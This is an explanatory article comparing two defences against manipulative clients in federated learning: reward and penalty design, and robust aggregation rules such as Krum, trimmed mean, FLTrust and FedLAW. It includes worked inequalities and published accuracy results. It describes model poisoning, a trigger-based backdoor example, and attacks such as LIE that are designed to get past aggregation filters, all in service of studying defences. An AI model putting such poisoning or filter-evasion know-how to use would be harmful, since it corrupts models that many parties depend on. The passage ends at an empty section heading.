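# Deterring manipulative clients in federated learning by reward design, compared with detecting and excluding them

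## How clients can manipulate a shared model, and the two ways to respond

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes and sends every client the new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people photograph and type is good training data but often too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes keyboards from Google and Apple that already learned this way, and proposals to use the method for medical records,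 drug discovery and reinsurance.

Federated learning is designed so that the server never sees the clients' data. The server therefore has nothing to check an update against, and a client can send a false one. There are two broad responses. Under exclusion, the server tries to recognise suspicious updates and removes them, or gives them less weight, before they reach the model. Under deterrence, it sets payments and penalties so that a client who weighs gains against losses does not want to send a false update.

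### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data better, usually by gradient descent, which moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error. The client then sends back an update, which is either the adjusted parameters or the change in them. The server averages the updates to produce the model for the next round. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a client with n_k of the round's n training examples has weight n_k/n in the average.

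For federated learning on phones, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices a round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one device will probably take part only once. A consortium of organisations typically has 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round. One manipulative client can therefore do a great deal of damage in a consortium of hospitals, though it may hardly matter among phones.

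A plain average doesn't protect a shared model from manipulation. Suppose ten clients with equal weight each send a single number. If nine send 1, the tenth can bring the average to −1 by sending −19. The −19 is easy to notice, but a client that takes part in many rounds can make a smaller change in each one. Avent and colleagues also note that attackers who know the model or the other updates can match the size and spread of honest updates.

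In federated learning the data stay with the clients, so an engineer who suspects bad data can't open the files to check. If a bug on one phone inverts the pixels of every image, the server has no direct way to find out. The server may not even see individual updates, because some systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. Even a server that sees each update has no standard for judging it, because clients' data differ (this is called heterogeneity). An honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, and Avent and colleagues warn that a defence can mistake such users for noise.

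### Why a client sends a false update

Manipulation here means sending an update other than the one the protocol specifies, whatever the client's motive. Distinguishing motives is useful because a penalty that deters one kind of client may not deter another.

Some clients want to do harm. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack, or backdoor, causes a specific error without lowering general accuracy. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the model learns to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. Other clients want an advantage over a rival. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) considers firms that train together and then compete for the same customers, so each gains when the others' models are poor.

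A client can also manipulate the model without meaning harm. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) shows that a client whose data differ from the rest can exaggerate its update to steer the average model towards its own data. A client may also add noise to its update to protect its privacy.

A client may also free-ride to avoid work. Training takes computing time and gathering data is more expensive still, so the client sends something that takes little effort to produce but passes for work, and collects the model or the reward. Free-riding is older than federated learning. SETI@home, a volunteer project that spread the search for extraterrestrial radio signals over home computers, rewarded its users only with leaderboard points, yet someone still released a modified program that did no computation and returned bogus results.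 This case was one of the inspirations for *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008).

Finally, clients can send bad updates by accident. A cheap camera may take blurred pictures, or a user may tap the wrong button and mislabel an example. Avent and colleagues consider such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

Clients have more opportunities to manipulate training in open networks, where anyone can join and be paid. *AuditFL* (2026), a protocol that keeps a public record of open federated training, considers participants who create many accounts (Sybil identities), withhold the files they promised or misreport their results.

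### Byzantine and rational clients

The usual model of a bad client comes from research on distributed computer systems, where a Byzantine participant is one that may do anything, even against its own interest. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) found this model too crude for the system they were building, a backup service in which co-workers or students in a dormitory store one another's files. The older theory treated every departure from the protocol as a fault and had to assume a limit on the number of faults. That assumption is reasonable for broken machines but hard to defend when every member would save disk space by cheating.

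Aiyer and colleagues split participants into three classes. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it. Rational participants follow it unless breaking it raises their net benefit, counting costs such as bandwidth and the threat of fines. Byzantine participants may break it for any reason. Aiyer and colleagues' own design did not rely on altruists. It assumed that slightly under a third of the participants could be Byzantine and that the rest were rational. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2010) later applied the three classes to outsourced computing on the internet, arguing that such a large pool of participants will include all three.

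The Byzantine class includes broken machines and vandals, but also participants pursuing a coherent goal that the designer did not know about. A firm that takes money from an outsider to ruin the model is rational in the everyday sense, but it is effectively Byzantine if the mechanism's designer did not account for that payment. Aiyer and colleagues also put colluding participants in this class. They relied on a trusted authority to admit members so that nobody could enter under several names, but open networks have no such authority.

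Exclusion suits Byzantine clients because it depends on the update, not the client's motive. For example, a server might replace the average with a median to limit the influence of extreme values. Deterrence works by changing the client's incentives, so it does nothing about a vandal who ignores the fine or a phone with a faulty camera. It is more useful when every client can gain by cheating and a filter has no honest majority to use as a standard. Dorner and colleagues therefore aim to prevent manipulation, whereas methods for Byzantine clients are designed to tolerate it.

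In practice the two responses overlap, because a filter that removes most of a false update also gives the client less reason to send it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) models this as a game in which attackers choose how strongly to poison their updates and the server chooses how closely to inspect them. As the server inspects more closely, the attacker's best response is to poison less.

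### Four terms from game theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. A mechanism (here, the rules for payments and penalties) is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each client's best choice, usually assuming the others are honest. Chakarov and colleagues use an approximate version, in which an honest client's payoff is within a small amount ε of the best it could get.

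That assumption about the others matters a lot. Belenkiy and colleagues consider an employer who gives the same job to several contractors and checks the answers only if they disagree. A contractor does best to work honestly if at least one of the others does, but if all the others submit the same lazy guess, it does best to submit that guess too, because the answers will match and the employer won't check them. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Their remedy is a bounty for any contractor whose correct answer exposes a wrong one, which makes it worthwhile to work honestly even when the others don't.

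The participation constraint requires that an honest client gain more by joining than by staying out. Budget balance means that the payments among clients sum to zero, so the server neither gains nor loses. This matters because a server that keeps the fines has a reason to accuse clients. *AuditFL* allows for a dishonest coordinator that leaves out updates it has received or applies a weak scoring rule.

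### When honesty pays

Let an honest client earn a reward R for a round of work that costs it c. Its payoff is R − c. A manipulator gains an extra g, which counts both the effort it saves and any outside gain, such as the profit from a rival's worse model. The server catches it with probability q, and it then loses R and pays a fine F. If it keeps g whether or not the server catches it, its average payoff is

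R − c + g − q(R + F).

Honesty is therefore at least as good when

g ≤ q(R + F).

Suppose the reward is R = 10 and the gain from manipulation is g = 2. With no fine, the server has to catch a manipulator one time in five (q = 0.2) to deter it. A fine of 90 raises the sum at stake to 100, so q = 0.02 is enough. Designers like fines because a large one can replace a lot of checking. But if g is 500, the same fine doesn't deter manipulation, since even certain detection costs the manipulator only 100.

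This result depends on the assumption that a manipulator who is caught keeps g. If the whole 500 instead depends on the false update reaching the model, and the server discards every update it catches, then detection removes the gain as well as triggering the fine. Honesty is then the better choice when 500(1 − q) ≤ 100q, that is, when q is at least 0.83. That detection rate is demanding but possible, whereas without exclusion no rate would be high enough.

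The reasoning goes back to Belenkiy and colleagues, who model an employer (the "boss") sending computing jobs to strangers. A contractor can do the job properly or use a shortcut that costs less but is sometimes wrong. Comparing the payoffs gives the inequality above, with the saved computing cost in place of g. Their theorem is stricter, because a boss cannot know what a shortcut saves each contractor. It requires a fine high enough that cheating loses money on average even if the shortcut is free. With a reward of 10 and a fine of 90, this needs q = 0.1, five times the 0.02 above.

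The stricter rule sets g equal to R, which is the worst case when contractors are lazy. Nobody would take a job whose reward didn't cover the cost of the work, so the effort a cheat saves can't be worth more than the reward. A mechanism built against laziness can therefore be safe even if its designer knows nothing about the contractors' costs. An outside gain has no such limit, so a mechanism built against competitors needs some estimate of what a rival's bad model is worth to them. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, by Khouzani, Pham and Cid, uses incentives because cryptographic proofs, which can detect dishonest computation almost with certainty, remain too expensive for ordinary jobs. It assumes that contractors are lazy rather than malicious.

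Belenkiy and colleagues claim only to limit the damage from malicious contractors. In their scheme, the boss gives no work to any contractor whose account cannot cover the fine, so a saboteur has to do some jobs properly to keep getting work. If the boss catches half of the wrong answers and the fine is ten times the reward, a saboteur can afford to get at most 18 per cent of its answers wrong. A saboteur that exceeds this limit is eventually excluded because its account can no longer cover the fine.

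Recent designs for federated learning add terms to the same inequality. In *FedMark-FM* (2026), a market for contributions to large shared models, poisoning is unprofitable if the chance of detection times the audit penalty, plus a discount for contributions that look risky, is at least as large as the gain from poisoning. *SettleFL* (2026), a protocol for paying clients through a blockchain, sets rewards, penalties and costs so that honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. Its analysis covers a single round, on the grounds that the first offence triggers a dispute that ends the process.

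### False alarms

In the scheme proposed by Belenkiy and colleagues, the boss can redo a contractor's job and compare the answers, so it never fines a contractor who was right. A federated server cannot repeat the training because it does not have the clients' data. It has to judge updates by indirect signs, so it will sometimes punish honest clients.

Let e be the overall probability that an honest client suffers the penalty. Its payoff drops to R − c − e(R + F), and the deterrence condition becomes

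g ≤ (q − e)(R + F).

Only the difference between the two probabilities deters. Honest clients must also still want to join, which requires

R − c − e(R + F) ≥ 0.

With R = 10, c = 2, F = 90 and g = 2 the figures come out as follows.

| False-alarm probability e | Honest client's average payoff | Smallest q that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | −2 | 0.12 |

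When the false-alarm rate e is 0.10, the honest client quits because of the fine that made light checking sufficient. Without the fine, it would have lost 1 instead of 10 to false alarms at that rate.

In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) derive the same structure from a more general model. The sanction must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the difference in exposure to detection between cheating and behaving well. If the exposure is equal, no sanction deters cheating. Kim and colleagues also find an upper limit, above which the sanction starts to deter harmless cooperation between clients. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations run by someone else, has a participation condition of the same form, in which the reward must cover the cost of the work plus a small rate times the deposit at risk.

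A single figure for e leaves out how the risk of a false alarm varies between clients. Suppose a test wrongly flags honest hospitals 2 per cent of the time on average, but flags the one that treats a rare disease 10 per cent of the time. On the numbers above, that hospital leaves, and the model loses the data that is hardest to get elsewhere.

The two conditions together put a ceiling on what fines can do. The participation constraint limits R + F to (R − c)/e, and substituting this into the deterrence condition gives

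g ≤ (q/e − 1)(R − c).

The largest gain the server can deter depends on the ratio of true to false alarms. If the server catches half of all manipulators and wrongly punishes 5 per cent of honest clients, it can deter a client with R − c = 8 from manipulating for a gain of up to 72. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent raises that limit to 392, provided the server increases the fine accordingly.

A server can also raise the reward and the fine together. At the original rates of 0.5 and 0.05, a reward of 58 and a fine of 1,055 would deter even a client that could gain 500 by manipulating the model, and an honest client would still come out 0.35 ahead on average. But the honest client would have to deposit more than a thousand and have a one-in-twenty chance of losing it each round.

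## Filtering out suspicious updates with robust aggregation

Robust aggregation can protect the model from false updates without identifying who sent them. The server replaces the average with a rule whose result changes only slightly when a minority of the updates are false.

Suppose seven clients each send one number: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5 and 5. The plain average is 2.14, although five of the seven clients sent a number close to 1.

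### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can control any fixed weighted sum of the updates, not just the average, as long as the client's weight isn't zero. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets, as McMahan and colleagues do, therefore gives no protection.

Blanchard and colleagues consider two simple repairs. The server could use the update closest to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat this, because an extreme update from one of them shifts the centre of the set. Alternatively, if up to f of the m clients may be Byzantine, the server could examine every group of m − f updates and keep the most tightly packed one. That resists collusion but takes far too long, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ groups when m = 100 and f = 30.

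Their own rule, Krum (the name of a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire), compares each update only with its nearest neighbours:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the m − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the model and discards the rest. If several updates tie, it takes the one from the client with the lowest number.

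With f = 2 in the example, each score is the sum of three distances. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, while 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14 and each 5 scores 29.65. If the clients are numbered in the order of the list, Krum returns 0.9.

The proof requires 2f + 2 < m, so honest clients must outnumber Byzantine ones by at least three. With seven clients, f can be at most 2. If the server sets f = 4, each score contains only one distance, and the two fives win with a score of zero because they are identical.

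Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient, and don't scatter too widely around it. For m = 7 and f = 2, the true gradient must be more than 7.3 times as large as the typical deviation of an honest update. The five clustered numbers narrowly miss this condition, since their average is 1.0 and 7.3 times their standard deviation is about 1.16. Krum still gave a good answer, so the guarantee is quite conservative. Clients can reduce the scatter by computing each update from more examples. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best parameters, so late in training the condition fails for any fixed number of examples.

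Krum's main drawback is that it discards all but one of the honest updates. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. In the example, the three lowest-scoring updates average exactly 1.0. Engineers often prefer MultiKrum because it performs better, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better under realistic conditions.

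### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter of the model separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle client value for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the top fraction β and the bottom fraction β of the values, then averages the rest. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to have some idea of the share of clients that are Byzantine, because β must be at least as large as that share.

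Dropping two values at each end of the example leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.1. The median is also 1.1. The first five numbers alone average 1.0. The trimmed mean is slightly too high because the server dropped 0.8 and 0.9 to balance dropping the two fives.

If the two fives are false, the rule has protected the model from them. It would have done the same if the two clients had sent 5,000, because only the rank of the dropped values matters, not their size.

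But the fives could also come from two honest hospitals that treat a disease the other five rarely see. In that case 2.14 is the right answer, and the rule has removed their contribution. The server can't tell the two cases apart from the seven numbers alone. Further rounds may not help, since the two hospitals' data stay unusual and the server may drop their updates each time. Unlike a wrongly fined client, a wrongly excluded one loses no money and may not notice, but the model will be less accurate for the two hospitals' patients.

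Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they divided among the clients at random. Byzantine clients trained on wrong labels, with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y, so their updates were wrong but not extreme.

| Model and clients | Average, no attack | Average, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 Byzantine | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
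| Neural network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

The simple model recovered almost all of its lost accuracy. The neural network remained 3.6 points below its original accuracy with the trimmed mean and 6.9 points below with the median. Yin and colleagues did not test the robust rules without an attack, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the false updates and how much from the information the rules discard.

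### The error that no rule removes

How much damage remains after filtering? Yin and colleagues answer this for m clients that each hold n training examples, all from the same distribution, when a fraction α of the clients is Byzantine. The error in the learned parameters is of order

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The first term is the error caused by Byzantine clients. An honest client has only n examples, so its update differs from the true gradient by an amount of order 1/√n by chance. A false update within that range looks like an honest one, and a fraction α of such updates can shift the result by about α/√n. The second term is sampling error, which falls as the total number of examples nm grows.

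If α = 0.1, n = 100 and m = 1,000, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.003. With 100,000 clients instead of 1,000, the second term falls to 0.0003 but the first is still 0.01. The two terms are equal when m = 1/α², which is 100 clients here. Beyond that point, recruiting more clients brings little benefit if a tenth of them are still Byzantine.

A better filter can't remove the first term either. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate, even on the simple task of estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. The trimmed mean achieves the rate, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters, when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Neural networks don't have such a loss, so the theory guarantees only that their training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

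The first term shrinks if each client has more data. It also shrinks if fewer clients cheat, which is the goal of deterrence. Halving α halves the unavoidable damage, which no change to an already optimal aggregation rule can do.

The choice between the two rules depends on what information the server has. The median's error bound has an extra term of order 1/n. In the example this term is 0.01, as large as the error the Byzantine clients add, so the median suits clients with plenty of data better than phones with a few examples each. The trimmed mean's bound has β in place of α, so trimming 30 per cent at each end when only 10 per cent of clients are Byzantine triples the first term.

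### Checking updates against a small trusted dataset

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assess each client's update against the other clients' updates. *FLTrust* (2020) proposes giving the server its own standard. The server collects a clean dataset of about 100 examples and trains on it in each round, as a client would. Google, for instance, has had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce such data.

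The server then computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. This cosine becomes the client's trust score, with negative values set to zero. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, so that no client gains influence by sending a very large one. The new update is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

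Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). If a client sends (6, 8), the server shrinks it to the length of its own update, giving (0.6, 0.8), and weights it by 0.6, its cosine similarity to the server's update. A client that sends (0.8, 0.6) keeps its update and gets a weight of 0.8. A client that sends (−3, 0) gets no weight because its update points in the opposite direction. The weighted average is about (0.71, 0.69).

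Under this rule, the combined update can never be longer than the server's own update or point in the opposite direction, even if most clients are malicious. *FLTrust* therefore proves an error bound that holds for any number of malicious clients, which is impossible for rules that depend on an honest majority.

However, the bound has two demanding conditions: the loss must be strongly convex, and the clients' data and the trusted data must all come from the same distribution. The error that remains after long training is proportional to √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the size of the trusted dataset. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a large model. The practical evidence for the method comes from experiments, in which it worked as long as the trusted data did not differ too much from the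 clients' data.

The server can still exclude honest outliers. In the two-parameter example, a client that sends (0, 2) gets a trust score of zero. If the first parameter concerns common diseases and the second a rare one that is missing from the trusted dataset, the server has excluded the only client that could help train the model on the rare disease. The server's operator could add such cases to the trusted dataset, but only if the operator knows about them and can obtain examples.

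### Honest majorities and unlike data

Without trusted data, robust aggregation needs an honest majority. If half the clients send one value and half send another, a server that knows nothing else has no reason to prefer either group. Protection also weakens well before Byzantine clients reach half. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly modified version of Krum. The squared distance between Krum's result and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the honest updates' own average squared distance from that average, where *Fixing by Mixing* puts κ at

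κ = 6(1 + f/(m − 2f)).

With 100 clients, κ is 6.75 for 10 Byzantine clients, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49.

Heterogeneity makes the bound worse because κ multiplies the spread of the honest updates. If all clients draw from one distribution, this spread comes from chance and shrinks as they gather more data. But updates from a children's hospital and a cancer clinic will still differ however many patients each adds.

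*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that heterogeneity also lowers the share of Byzantine clients that any rule can tolerate. It describes the differences between honest clients by two numbers, G and B. The average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is at most G² + B² times the squared length of that mean. G therefore covers disagreement that persists even when the mean gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with it. The largest tolerable share of Byzantine clients is not one half but

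1/(2 + B²).

If B = 0, the limit is still a half. If B = 1, so that honest clients can differ from their mean by as much as the mean itself, the limit is a third, and if B = 2 it is a sixth. A consortium with B = 2 and 12 members could therefore fail with two Byzantine clients. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that every rule leaves some error even below the limit.

### Learning the weights during training

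*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes FedLAW, which adjusts each client's weight during training instead of applying a fixed rule. It aims to work better than earlier methods when clients' data differ.

The server first collects gradients as usual and uses the current weights to compute a trial model. It sends the trial model to the clients, who return a new set of gradients and the model's loss on their own data. The server then shifts weight towards clients whose gradients help reduce the weighted loss. It sets all but the s largest weights to zero, caps the rest and updates the model. The theory still requires roughly an honest majority (2f + 2 ≤ m), and its error bound grows with the differences between honest clients.

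Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, of which 10 to 40 per cent were malicious. They used MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). On the ten-class datasets, each class had its own group of 20 clients, which received a share q of that class's examples. The data differed greatly between groups when q was 0.9 and more moderately when it was 0.6.

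The table gives accuracy on MNIST with q = 0.9 and 40 per cent malicious clients. Bulyan is an older rule that combines Krum with the median, and LIE is a published attack designed to get past filters.

| Rule | Wrong labels | Reversed gradients | LIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.1% | 10.0% | 84.2% |
| Krum | 75.6% | 61.9% | 11.6% |
| Median | 72.8% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.2% | 52.4% | 56.7% |
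| Bulyan | 87.5% | 83.8% | 21.2% |
| FedLAW | 87.5% | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Against reversed gradients, the plain average does no better than guessing among ten digits, while FedLAW keeps its accuracy above 87 per cent. Against wrong labels, FedLAW only matches Bulyan. The results against the LIE attack are the most troubling, because the plain average beats every robust rule tested. The best robust rule, which limits the size of each update, reached 82.7 per cent, close enough to the plain average that the difference could be chance, but FedLAW was 14 points behind.

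A filter can also do more harm than the attack. On CIFAR-10 with q = 0.6 and 10 per cent of clients using wrong labels, plain averaging reached 72.2 per cent accuracy, FedLAW 74.6 per cent and Krum only 27.7 per cent. The attack was fairly weak, but Krum discarded 199 of the 200 updates.

On CIFAR-100, also with wrong labels and q = 0.6, FedLAW's accuracy fell from 42.3 to 37.5 per cent as the share of malicious clients rose from 10 to 40 per cent, while the plain average's accuracy fell from 40.9 to 26.9 per cent. With q = 0.9, FedLAW's advantage almost disappeared. When 40 per cent of clients were malicious, it reached 21.5 per cent and the plain average reached 19.7 per cent.

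These comparisons give the filters an advantage, because Parsa and colleagues set Krum, the trimmed mean and FedLAW using the true share of malicious clients, which a real server wouldn't know. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also classes Krum, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean as rules that need the number of attackers in advance. For a server without that knowledge, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting FedLAW with all clients and gradually lowering s.

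A wrong guess about the number of malicious clients matters because FedLAW excludes a minimum number of clients whether or not anyone is cheating. On MNIST with wrong labels, q = 0.9 and 80 malicious clients out of 200, it gave almost no weight to about 95 per cent of the malicious clients and about 5 per cent of the honest ones. But if the server prepares for 80 malicious clients and all 200 are honest, at least 80 honest clients get no weight. If the server also fined every client it excluded, it would punish at least 40 per cent of the honest clients. The more cheating the fines deterred, the larger the share of fined clients who would be honest. Parsa and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the case without malicious clients, so how much these exclusions would harm the model is unknown.

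The experiments also leave FedLAW little room to weight the honest clients differently. With 40 per cent malicious clients, at most 120 clients can have nonzero weight, and because each client's weight is capped at 1/110, at least 110 must have some. The result must be close to an equal average over the clients it keeps. Most of FedLAW's advantage in these tests therefore probably comes from better choices about which clients to exclude.

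Even a filter that excluded every malicious client and no honest ones would lose data that the model needs. Parsa and colleagues made the test harder by placing the malicious clients together in a few groups. When 40 per cent of clients are malicious, they fill the groups for four of the ten digits, and with q = 0.9 the honest clients hold less than 7 per cent of the examples of those digits. In the wrong-label attack, the malicious clients have good images, so a payment that persuaded them to send useful updates would have kept their data in the model.

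FedLAW also depends on the losses that clients report, which a malicious client can misreport. In a test with moderate under-reporting on MNIST, the malicious clients' weights still fell almost to zero, but this took about 28 rounds instead of 22.

Attacks that adapt to the server's aggregation rule have reduced the protection that published rules give, and Yue and colleagues warn against treating existing defences as secure. They also cite work suggesting that researchers may have overstated the danger, because many published attacks assume that the attacker knows a lot about the honest clients' updates or the server's rule.

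### What filtering costs the server

A plain average requires one pass over the updates. Krum compares every pair of clients, and its running time grows as m²(d + log m), where d is again the number of parameters. A round with 200 clients has 19,900 pairs, which is manageable. A round with 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million, and each comparison covers every parameter of the model. *FLTrust* criticises Krum for this amount of computation. Its own method needs only one comparison per client, plus the server's training on the small dataset each round. The median and the trimmed mean need no pairwise comparisons, but the server must sort the clients' values separately for every parameter.

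FedLAW needs more memory because the server stores two complete sets of gradients. With 200 clients and a million parameters at four bytes each, they take up 1.6 gigabytes. With seven billion parameters, they would take up about 11 terabytes.

FedLAW also needs a second exchange of messages whenever it updates the weights. Parsa and colleagues update them only in the first 20 rounds, since the weights hardly change afterwards. This adds 20 exchanges to the 200 rounds of training on MNIST or the 400 on CIFAR-10. They assume that attacks begin early. If attacks may begin later, the server has to keep updating the weights, which requires more exchanges.

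All these rules also reduce privacy, because the server must see each client's update to compare, sort or weight it. That rules out ordinary secure aggregation. A consortium that wants both filtering and privacy has to find a way to run the filter on encrypted updates, or trust the server with the individual ones.

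## Penalties that make competing firms report honestly

Robust aggregation doesn't require knowing why clients cheat, but it leaves an error that recruiting more clients doesn't remove. Dorner and colleagues instead assume that clients cheat because they are firms competing with one another. Under this assumption, the server can calculate how large a penalty must be to make honest reporting each firm's best strategy.

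### A game between competitors

In the simplest version of the game, the clients estimate an average in a single round instead of training a neural network. Suppose ten retailers want to estimate the average weekly spending of people in their region, and each has a sample of its own customers. A retailer that uses only its own sample has an average squared error of s², partly by chance and partly because its customers aren't quite typical. If all N retailers send their true sample means and the server returns their average, this error falls to s²/N, or 0.1s² for ten retailers.

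Each client's reward is

(average squared error of the other clients) − λ × (its own squared error).

A client with λ = 1 cares equally about its own error and its rivals' average error, while one with λ close to zero cares almost only about harming its rivals.

Each client first chooses what to send, and can add random noise or a fixed shift (a bias) to its true sample mean. Up to a point, adding noise has the same effect as hiding a random part of its data. The client then chooses how to use the average it gets back. Since it knows what it added, it can subtract its own manipulation. It then mixes the corrected average with its own sample mean, giving its own mean a weight w between 0 (full trust in the others) and 1 (no trust).

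A client can therefore manipulate without harming itself. With ten clients, a tenth of any noise that one of them adds ends up in the average. Noise of variance 1 raises the other clients' squared error by 1/10² = 0.01 and leaves the sender's own error unchanged. Doubling the variance doubles this harm, so every client wants to add more noise.

The others can protect themselves by raising w. But as long as the noise is finite, the average still contains some information, so a client's best w stays below 1 and its rivals can still harm it. Dorner and colleagues conclude that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every client's manipulation is finite, because at least one client would always want to add more. In the limit, nobody gains from the collaboration.

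Unlimited noise is unrealistic because any server would notice implausible data, such as a retailer reporting that its customers spend a billion a week. Dorner and colleagues therefore also analyse a game in which clients can add only limited noise and no bias. Every client adds as much noise as the limit allows and relies more on its own data to compensate for the others' noise. The paper's formulas give the following results for ten clients.

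| Largest noise variance allowed | Weight on own data | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10s² |
| s² | 0.09 | 0.18s² |
| 10s² | 0.50 | 0.55s² |
| 100s² | 0.91 | 0.92s² |

A server that could limit the noise to the natural spread of honest updates would therefore preserve most of the benefit of collaboration, even if every client cheated. The problem is larger manipulations that still pass the server's checks.

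### Charging clients for their distance from the average

The proposed penalty for client i is

C‖m_i − m̄‖²,

where m_i is the client's update, m̄ is the average of all the updates and C is a constant that the server chooses. The double bars with the square denote squared distance. The idea comes from peer prediction, which rewards people for reports that help to predict other people's reports. To compute the penalty, the server needs only the updates. It doesn't have to know the true answer or decide who cheated.

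The server then shares out each client's penalty equally among the other N − 1 clients, so client i's net payment is

C‖m_i − m̄‖² − (1/(N − 1)) × (the sum of the other clients' penalties).

Suppose one of ten clients adds noise of variance 1. The average moves a tenth of the way with it, so the client's distance from the average changes by nine tenths of the noise, and its expected penalty rises by 0.9²C = 0.81C. The other nine clients are now slightly further from the average as well, and their penalties rise by 0.1²C = 0.01C each. The cheat receives a ninth of each of these increases, 0.01C in total, so cheating costs it 0.8C overall. It gains 0.01 from its rivals' larger errors. Honesty is the better choice when

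0.8C > 0.01, or C > 1/80.

For N clients the condition is C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three clients and 1/9,800 for a hundred. The required penalty falls quickly as N grows because a client in a large group has little influence on the average but still pays for nearly all of its own distance from it. The method fails with two clients because both are always equally far from their average, so their payments cancel regardless of what they send.

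Dorner and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that above this threshold it is a Nash equilibrium for every client to send its true mean and trust the average fully. The proof also shows that adding no noise is best whatever the others do, but sending an unbiased report is best only if the others are unbiased too. If all ten retailers added 5 to their reports, none would move further from the average, and a retailer that stopped on its own would have to pay a penalty. Belenkiy and colleagues found the same weakness among contractors who all submit the same lazy guess. Dorner and colleagues accept that dishonest equilibria exist but think firms would struggle to coordinate on one, because honesty is the obvious common choice. When every λ is at least 1, honesty also gives the clients the highest total reward of any equilibrium.

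An honest firm that stays out has a squared error of s² instead of 0.1s², but its nine rivals also do slightly worse without its data. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that joining is better for the firm if there are more than two clients, the others join and are honest, and λ is above N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.12 for ten clients. The proof drops a term that favors joining, and keeping it lowers the threshold to 1/(N − 1)², or about 0.012. An honest firm would therefore stay out only if it cared about almost nothing except its rivals' failure.

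Honest clients don't lose money on average. When N = 10, an honest client's expected squared distance from the average is 0.9s², so it expects to pay 0.9Cs². If the other clients are also honest, each expects to pay the same amount, and the client expects to receive 0.9Cs² as its share of their payments. Fines with false alarms, by contrast, reduce every honest client's average payoff. The server keeps none of the money, so the budget balances.

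However, the payments cancel only on average, and only if no client can tell in advance that its data are unusual. In the earlier example, seven clients sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5 and 5. Each client that sent 5 pays a net 5.70C, and each of the other five receives between 1.72C and 2.79C. If the fives came from two honest hospitals with rare cases, those hospitals are paying the others despite contributing the most informative data, and they will pay again in the next round.

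Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect to be outliers may therefore choose not to participate. They recommend the mechanism only for firms whose data plausibly come from a common distribution.

### Setting the penalty without knowing the motive

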